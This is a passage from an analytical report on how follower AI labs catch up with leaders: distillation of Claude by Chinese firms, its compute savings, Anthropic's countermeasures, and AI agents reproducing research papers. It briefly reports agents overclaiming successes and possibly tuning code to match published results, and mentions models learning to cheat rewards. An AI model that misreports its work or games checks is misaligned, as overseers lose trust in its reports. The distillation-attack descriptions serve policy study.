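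Collecting a model's answers also doesn't teach the follower's engineers how the leader built its training tasks, which rewards the model learned to cheat, or how to keep thousands of chips running. When the leader releases a better model, the follower has to collect answers again. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

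Distillation also requires a student model that is already capable. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of data, or about 5,000 for each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Training a 32-billion-weight model on that data once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about five hours on 100 chips at the speed assumed earlier. But Alibaba had already trained its Qwen2.5 models on as many as 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many. Distillation built on that training with little extra compute, and a lab without a strong base model would have had to train one first or download someone else's.

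### How much compute distillation saves

The table compares R1 with four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compiled the figures. AIME is the mathematics competition mentioned above, MATH is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
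| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA, where random guessing among four options would score 25 percent. One likely reason is that a small model can learn a method for solving equations but cannot store everything a graduate student knows about chemistry.

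Because of this difference, the estimated saving depends on the test. Epoch finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A lab that wants to match a frontier model on a wide range of tasks should therefore expect a saving closer to the GPQA figure, or smaller, although one that cares only about mathematics can save far more.

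Epoch offers two other pieces of evidence about the broader saving. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and in one comparison people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. However, the smaller models are worse at recalling facts, and distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use.

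These clues are the basis for Epoch's guess, mentioned earlier, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. The guess combines different kinds of savings, in data, weights and pretraining compute, and Epoch calls its evidence patchy. It still rules out the idea that distillation is a minor convenience.

### The accusations of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about distillation from closed American models comes from the companies that own those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting Claude's answers on an industrial scale without permission. In September it reported much larger numbers and more companies.

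| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
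| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

Anthropic said the labs wanted Claude's reasoning and its skill at coding and using tools. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

These counts are a poor measure of how much the labs learned. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the answers, so at least some of these exchanges served customers as well as possibly supplying training data. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington think tank, stresses that nobody has independently verified the counts Anthropic published earlier in the year.

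A combined total can mislead, even when it is correct, if the labs' shares differ widely. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the 16 million exchanges reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that this total, divided among the three labs, would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning dataset, about 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude. An equal split would give each lab 8 to 21 times as many tokens as that dataset. But MiniMax had most of the exchanges. By the same estimate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset.

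The strongest official claim is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), by the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and said it made development much faster and cheaper. They also objected to DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of producing the data DeepSeek had taken.

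The advisory gives little evidence for the word "core". The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the collection, which show that the companies valued the data but not how much of their models' ability came from it. The advisory also gets some details wrong or words them badly. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models months after R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek might have used them to train later versions, but not the original R1.

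Chinese documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on American companies or agencies. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report in The Straits Times describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to a company short of chips because an American model can answer a hard question once and a Chinese team can reuse the answer many times.

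These documents are good evidence that the practice was widespread, since the researchers described it themselves. They are weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because many of the projects trained small models for specific tasks.

Chinese officials do not deny that their companies distil. When American officials complained at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side called distillation a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to an American official cited by Reuters. Anthropic agrees that the method is standard and says that labs routinely use it on their own models. The disagreement is about using another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but a student model learns just as much from outputs used without permission.

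### How much do Chinese labs depend on it?

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the current lag at three to six months, so by his estimate it could grow to nearly six to twelve months.

Epoch's guess of a several-fold saving is a rough check on Khan's estimate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, three months of progress reduces it by a factor of 10^(3/12), or 1.8, and six months by a factor of 3.2. Khan's estimate therefore implies that distillation gives Chinese labs the equivalent of somewhat less than two to three times as much compute. That is at or a little below the low end of "several-fold", so the two estimates roughly agree, though neither is precise.

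The 80,000 Hours episode quoted earlier also implied a doubling, from six and a half months to thirteen, but attributed the entire difference to distillation. Better engineering, recruitment from American companies and published research must account for some of it, so that estimate is probably too high.

The American official who described the Chengdu meetings said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner (2026) told the Senate that distillation clearly helps, but that several other factors were at least as important and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests solely on theft. More than half of the leading AI researchers,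 as measured by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, though many of them work outside China.

SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index of ability puts Chinese models about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 points behind that November. The agencies date the large distillation campaigns from late 2024, so the gap widened while they were under way. It might have widened more without them, but distillation clearly does not guarantee that a follower keeps up.

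CNAS argues that experienced companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly put this much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is reasonable, but a company will pay for any data that saves it more than the data costs, even if it could manage without it. CNAS also admits that the pattern of test scores is ambiguous. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, which may be the easiest skills to distil but may also be the ones Chinese companies care most about.

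A better objection to the idea that followers depend completely on the leader is that they still need their own reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that a model usually learns to reason in many settings through large-scale trial and error. A student model trained only on correct solutions may be unable to recover from mistakes the teacher never made. Epoch concludes that followers must still build the tasks, checkers and software to run them, which depend on know-how that distillation doesn't transfer.

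Distillation makes that training more productive, though. As CNAS explains, a model that can already solve some of the hard problems gets useful feedback from the start, so a distilled model can skip many rounds of trial and error. This makes it hard to say how much of its final ability came from the teacher.

In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, according to the Chinese technology blog LatePost. In the blog's paraphrase, he said that the method would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that "it will be difficult to truly surpass". He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. The company can accept falling behind for now because it has other income, but a start-up that sells only its models may not be able to wait.

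### Keeping the model or its reasoning private

A leader can prevent distillation by not letting outsiders use its model. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. If a lab keeps a model to itself for six months and a follower then needs three months to collect answers and train on them, the follower will take at least nine months to match the model through distillation.

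The leader gives up sales during the delay, which works only if no other lab offers an equally good teacher. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect answers on computer security from Claude Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Followers may also be able to learn from each other, because once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model and released the resulting model's weights, others can use that model as their teacher.

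A less costly defence is to sell the answers but hide the reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has called transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead. A follower with only the question and the final answer has to train its own model to find the steps in between, which again requires reinforcement learning.

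In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens and that the system wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. The measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and the company has said they may not work for long.

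KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform, and that distillers may have gone to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have become better at hiding.

A large percentage reduction can still leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99 percent, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students. Zhipu's 3.4 million would fall to 34,000, which would hurt Zhipu much more. Anthropic has not published the reduction for each company, so these figures are only illustrative. Matching a frontier model also takes more data than matching R1 on a few tests.

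### Which results would be telling

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions on models. The restrictions may help answer his question. If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, the supply of Claude's reasoning fell sharply within a few months, while the Chinese labs kept their staff, their methods and, at first, their chips. That would be a natural experiment, in which outside events change one factor much as a researcher would.

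The effect of the countermeasures will be hard to isolate. The American rule on rented chips took effect in November, only weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so some labs may lose both computing power and access to the models they learn from by early 2027. They also still have the transcripts they collected earlier, which will lose value only as newer models overtake the ones that wrote them. A Chinese model released this winter will therefore be weak evidence of whether the countermeasures work. The first useful evidence will come from models whose later training began after October.

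Comparing Chinese labs with each other would help to separate the two causes. ByteDance says it does not distil, but it has rented many chips abroad. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all collected large amounts of data from Claude. If these three lose ground to ByteDance as well as to the American labs, losing the models they distilled from is the more likely cause. If ByteDance falls back at least as far as they do, a shortage of chips probably matters more. Distillers concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks, so if a lab falls behind on those skills but not on others, a general shortage of chips is a poor explanation.

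If the financial accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu show a jump in spending on reinforcement learning, but their models don't improve to match, that would suggest the labs are paying for what they used to get from Claude.

If the lag nearly doubles over the next year in the labs that distilled most, and the comparison with ByteDance doesn't suggest that chips are the cause, Khan's estimate will look about right. If the lag stays the same, the labs' own methods may have been enough, or they may have found another model to distil. Only evidence that they were also collecting less from OpenAI, Google and the other American labs would suggest that their own methods were enough. The test should also use new questions, because a model trained on another model's answers to familiar questions may look better than it is.

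A direct experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that runs at frontier scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so it recommends smaller controlled experiments. Researchers could take an open base model such as Olmo 3, train one copy on examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning, and train another copy with reinforcement learning alone. The extra compute the second copy needed to match the first copy's scores would show how much compute distillation saves, at least for a model of that size.

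## Whether AI systems can recover or deepen know-how

A follower can also use a capable model as an engineer. An AI agent is a model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. If an agent can rebuild a method from a paper, or work out why a training run is failing, a follower may not need to hire someone who has done it before. But the leader probably has better agents, which can also use its private code and records of failed experiments. AI could therefore make the leader's experience easier to replace, or help the leader build experience that rivals can't get by hiring its staff.

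### Rebuilding a method from its paper

Papers leave out much of what a reader needs to repeat the work. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 papers from a major AI conference in 2024. The papers fully specified only 45.4 percent of these requirements. They were least complete on how to write the code. Missing settings, such as learning rates, made up about a quarter of the gaps.

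Li and colleagues, who applied Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to AI papers, built a system called PaperRepro to fill such gaps. It has a separate step for each kind:

- For relational knowledge, the agent reads the public code of related papers and decides which components to reuse, which to adapt and which to write itself.
- For somatic knowledge, it runs its code, compares the results with those in the paper, and revises.
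- For collective knowledge, it first practises on 191 other papers, grouped by similarity. It writes down lessons that recur within a group, and keeps those that also improve its results on a separate set of papers.

They tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph data. For each result they calculated

gap = |P − Q| ÷ max(P, Q)

where P is the performance of the original code and Q that of the agent's code. If the agent's code doesn't run, Q is zero and the gap is 100 percent.

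Every system in the comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. A simple general-purpose agent had an average gap of about 80 percent, compared with 34.7 percent for the best earlier system for reproducing papers and 10.0 percent for PaperRepro. The improvement must therefore have come from what the agent read and how it went about the work.

Li and colleagues then removed one step at a time to see how much worse the results became.

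| Step removed | Kind of knowledge | Gap, recommendation systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Comparing components with related papers' code | Relational | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Using lessons from many other papers | Collective | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Running the code and revising it | Somatic | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Removing the step for somatic knowledge did the most harm, which fits the idea that developers learn much of their craft by running things. But part of the harm arose simply because an agent that can't run its code can't fix even a basic bug, and code that crashes gets the worst possible score.

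The result for collective knowledge is more surprising, since Collins doubted that anyone could put such knowledge into words. The system's written lessons began with basic engineering rules, then moved on to training tricks and design advice. Li and colleagues gave the lessons to four other models, and all of them improved. Lessons compiled by a smaller model even helped larger ones. The system could record only the conventions that show up in public code and its own trial runs, so the result doesn't refute Collins. But those conventions may be most of what a newcomer to an open field needs.

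PaperRepro depends heavily on that public code. In two of the three fields, more than 70 percent of its first draft came from related papers. The agent also knew the published result while it was revising, so it may have closed some of the gap by adjusting its code until the results matched. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because experts who read the code gave it 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 for the best earlier system.

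### When the code is missing

Agents did much worse in a broader test with less help. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. The agents had to reproduce one published number from each paper within a set tolerance, using the paper and whatever the researchers had released with it. The best agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers released with code, data and weights. The best rate was 27 percent when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15 percent when there was no code.

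That 15 percent is five papers out of 33, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be from 7 to 31 percent. It is also not the best AI can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. They tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The results are a better guide to what a follower could do with a cheap model of its own than to what a leading lab could do.

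People don't always succeed at this either. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64 percent, without using the original code. The comparison is only rough because the papers and the standard of success were different.

More chips would not have helped the agents much. Failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of the available chip time. On the most demanding papers, which allowed 96 hours on an H100, the agents used 6 percent of that time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In successful attempts that involved rebuilding a method, the agent usually checked a component against a published number before using much compute on it.

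An experienced researcher does this out of habit, and a follower would want an agent to supply this sort of skill. The two strongest agents made the mistake less often than the two weakest, so better models may largely stop making it. For now, the agents also judge their own work poorly. They claimed 128 successes, but the grading confirmed only 73, so a follower would still need someone who could tell which successes were real.

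RECLAIM's results look much worse than PaperRepro's partly because it used a stricter standard, under which a result could be close to the original and still fall outside the tolerance. RECLAIM's agents also used weaker models, covered a wider range of subjects and had no library of lessons from earlier papers.

### A correction that the agents had read

An agent can have all the necessary information and still not know how to use it. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce 14 astronomy studies. Of the 13 published in *Nature*, 11 left open at least one choice that an agent had to make to get from the data to the published result.

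The fourteenth study reported that old stars near the centre of the Milky Way were spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs. The method left open which stars to include, whether to leave out part of the sky, and whether to correct a small bias in the measured distances. The team ran all twelve combinations and got answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one came close to the published value.

That combination included the distance correction. The agents had read the paper, which gave the correction's size, but they didn't realise it mattered for this calculation until they saw how much it changed the answer. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection immediately. The preprint still has blanks where the model names and number of runs should be, so it isn't clear how capable the agents were. Even so, the failure illustrates what could go wrong for a rival with a leaked recipe.

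The agents made up for their lack of understanding by trying every combination. That works when each attempt is a calculation on public data that takes little compute. A lab with three unresolved choices about a frontier training run can't do twelve full-size runs to settle them, so it needs either people who know the answers or small trials that predict them reliably.

### How far this is from a frontier model

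The largest RECLAIM tasks allowed 96 chip-hours. The earlier example, a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about 4.2 million chip-hours, over 40,000 times as much. Nobody has publicly tested whether an agent can manage such a run, where hardware fails several times a day and problems arise that never appeared in small trials.

The data and methods in these tests were also mostly public. RECLAIM excluded papers whose datasets an agent could not obtain, but a frontier lab keeps its training data private. Every test began with a paper that described the method at least partly. A follower trying to match a closed model may have only a vague idea of the method, as other labs did after OpenAI released o1.

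These experiments are therefore decent evidence that agents can recover know-how already spread across public papers and code. That helps a new lab catch up with the open research community, but it probably helps less in getting from the best published methods to those of the leading lab. Agents can still help indirectly there by doing routine engineering while the new lab's few experienced people concentrate on the rest.

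The follower can often rent the agents from the leader. If both labs' staff could use the same models, neither lab would gain much on the other. But leading labs use more capable models internally than they sell.

### What AI is doing for Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so the figure depends partly on the judgment of the system it describes.

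The 26 percent is a share of the work, not an increase in speed. Suppose it means 26 percent of the time the work used to take, Claude now does its share instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. The work would then take 74 percent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For research to speed up more than that, Claude would also have to help with the work that people lead.

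AI seems to be helping Anthropic improve its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Interviewees said the gain came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

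The main measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of ability. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

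The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general usefulness. Infobae also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look like acceleration. The 80 percent figure is a judgment that METR calls very uncertain. Even the central estimate would not establish that AI research has begun a self-sustaining acceleration, because a better model can speed up research once without leading to further speedups.

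METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. thezvi thinks the findings suggest that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. If the remaining human work is also the hardest to speed up, the next doubling could be much harder than the first.

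Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls. Those using its most capable internal model thought they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

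### Is the advantage private?

A speed-up increases Anthropic's lead only if its rivals gain less from AI than it does. The assessment covered only one company, so it can't show whether they do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one of METR's alternative calculations, which included models from all developers, gave an acceleration of 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR's explanations for the difference, as this little-known site reports them, are about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more to the tests. The difference therefore may not mean that Anthropic has pulled ahead of other developers.

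The best evidence for a private advantage is that Anthropic has better models than it sells. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that staff use its internal models in their research. A follower that rents Claude gets an older model. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, in one of Anthropic's published reports, to 1.9, so outsiders who look only at released models will tend to underestimate how fast the leader is moving. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration".

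Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap.

If Anthropic is right about that, some of its advantage comes from secrets rather than tacit knowledge. A rival could hardly use METR's full report of about 100 pages as a roadmap if the know-how existed only in people's practice. Anthropic may have been overcautious, and even a hint about which approach works can be valuable, as o1 showed. But Anthropic would have had less reason to remove so much if it believed its lead rested mainly on experience.

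### Experience in the records

AI assistance also changes what a lab writes down. An engineer who works alone may try five things in an afternoon and record only the one that worked. If she works through an agent, the transcript contains all the instructions, code, errors and abandoned ideas. Liu and colleagues point out that labs can therefore keep a nearly complete record of research with almost no extra effort. Earlier attempts to get researchers to document what didn't work mostly failed because it was extra work with no reward.

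Records of failed attempts could save a lot of money. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research engineering tasks and found that failures accounted for 90 percent of the cost. If a record let later agents avoid all those failures, the same work would cost about a tenth as much. The real saving will be much smaller, because an agent can know about a dead end and still fail for another reason.

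In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues turned papers and code into structured packages with full settings, evidence and a history of what had been tried. Agents using these packages answered 93.7 percent of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for agents with the usual paper and code. The packages raised agents' success at reproducing the results much less, from 57.4 to 64.4 percent, which fits the familiar gap between knowing about work and being able to do it.

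On five open-ended tasks, records of earlier failures helped agents make faster progress, but sometimes discouraged a capable agent from trying something different. An idea that failed on last year's model might work on this year's. A leading lab's records may therefore be most useful for refining what it already does and least useful when the field changes direction, which is when a follower has its best chance to overtake it.

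A lab can also train its models on these records. Each time a researcher accepts, rejects or corrects an agent's suggestion, that decision adds an example of research judgment to the record. Liu and colleagues suggest using such decisions as a training signal. With enough of them, a model might learn some of what a senior researcher knows about which experiments are worth running, even if the researcher can't explain it. Anthropic or OpenAI would have far more such data on frontier training than any outsider, and each new model would help produce more.

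### Know-how that someone can copy

A lab that loses a senior engineer to a rival keeps the know-how captured in the transcripts of her work and in the weights of any model it has trained on them. The rival may also gain less by hiring her. If agents did most of the debugging on a training run, she may remember the strategy but not the details that made it work. This would weaken recruitment, one of the best ways followers have had to catch up, though it is too early to know by how much.

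The drawback for the leader is that anyone who obtains the model's files has an exact copy of its skills. People needed practice to learn to build the laser Collins studied, but a copied model needs none to match the original. What the model has learned about unstable training runs, for example, is still tacit, because nobody can read it from the weights and put it into words, but it is no longer hard to transfer.

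Theft would then be worth more than it used to be. A thief who copies a model that is good at AI research also gets some of the ability to build its successor, provided the thief has enough chips to run the model and carry out experiments. Logs are harder to use on their own because they are full of references to the leader's code and machines, but a thief who also had the model could ask it to explain them.

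Distillation could also leak some of the skill, so the leader has another reason to keep its best research model private. The law is more useful, though, against someone who copies files than against a former engineer who uses what she has learned.

### Telling the two effects apart

The reproduction tests are the easiest to extend. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that researchers can rebuild it every year from new papers. If researchers add the leading models to the tests and the success rate on papers without code rises quickly for models that anyone can use, published methods will become easier to adopt. A rising rate would not prove that agents can recover what labs don't publish.

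A leading lab could test whether AI systems can recover its know-how. It could tell three agents only what one of its unpublished methods achieves, then measure how much compute each needs to find something equally good. One agent would use the lab's best internal model, another the best commercially available model, and the third the best open-weight model. None could have access to the lab's code or use a model trained on it, because the agent could then copy or recall the method instead of rediscovering it. If the open-weight model needed only slightly more compute than the internal one, AI would be reducing the advantage the lab gets from its know-how. If only the internal model succeeded, the lab would also have an advantage in finding new methods.

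The lab could then repeat the test on a new research problem, using the same model in both groups but giving only one group access to the lab's internal records. If that group needed half as much compute, the records would provide a compute factor of two on that problem, and a rival that stole them might gain about as much.

Assessments like METR's would also help if they covered several labs, including followers, using the same index and period. Labs will not want to publish the details, but an outside evaluator with access to all of them could report only the ratio of the leader's acceleration to each follower's. A ratio near one would mean that AI is speeding up all the labs about equally, while a ratio well above one would mean that the leader's agents help it more than the agents available to followers help them.

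## How long a technical lead lasts

If AI speeds up a leader and its followers equally, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability.

### Months and points

Suppose that a leader gains g points of ability a year and a follower reaches each level D months later. The gap between them at any moment is

gap = g × D ÷ 12

The best score on Epoch AI's index of ability has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a follower four months behind trails by about 5 points.

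If the leader's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and the follower still takes four months to reach each level, the gap grows from 5 points to 10 but the lag stays at four months. To maintain that lag, the follower has to double its pace too, which it can do by copying because the leader is producing more to copy. If the follower stayed at 15 points a year, it would be 20 points and eight months behind after a year.

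If the leader stops improving, the follower closes the original 5-point gap in four months. It then has nothing left to copy and can go further only through its own research.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats ability as one number and assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. It holds D fixed, although chips, secrecy, hiring and access to the leader's models can all change it. It also assumes that both labs improve smoothly, when they release a new AI system every few months.

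These jumps make any single lag hard to interpret. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long open-weight models took to match the older model, not how long they will need to get from 51 to 60.

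### Current estimates of the lag

Most recent estimates compare the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed American ones. Epoch AI has published several, which it lists in *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of them private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as The Decoder reported in *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

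| Source | Abilities compared | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
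| CAISI | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | 2026 | About 8 |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because test scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the scores. It used a generous standard, counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the uncertainty is wide enough that Kimi might be the better model.

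If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag is six months. This fits the simple model better, because at 15 points a year a six-month lag would produce a gap of 7.5 points, close to the average of 8 that Epoch measured. A four-month lag would produce a gap of only 5 points.

Private tests show longer lags than public ones, probably because developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* predicts an even longer lag on real work. But some errors in private testing can exaggerate the lag. People who run private tests often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty software can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one private test, which may have helped its models.

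It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk. CAISI found that it was growing, but The Decoder points out that it looks roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. These findings probably differ partly because they measure different abilities. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro close to the best American models in mathematics but much further behind in abstract reasoning and software development. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single "distance" hides such differences.

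Estimates for Chinese labs, open-weight or not, are similar. Epoch estimates an average lag of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Late in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as the controls on chips and distillation take effect. It reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. This 18-point gap isn't comparable with the 9-point gap of June, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between.

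Stanford's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). A percentage like this is hard to convert into time. Epoch's 8-point gap is also only about 5 percent of the leading model's score, but frontier models took roughly half a year to improve by that much.

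Rich American rivals are closer. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, almost exactly what Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months before.

### Models the public hasn't seen

All these estimates use release dates. To compare what labs have internally, one needs to know how long each of them kept its model before releasing it:

internal lag = public lag + months the leader waited − months the follower waited

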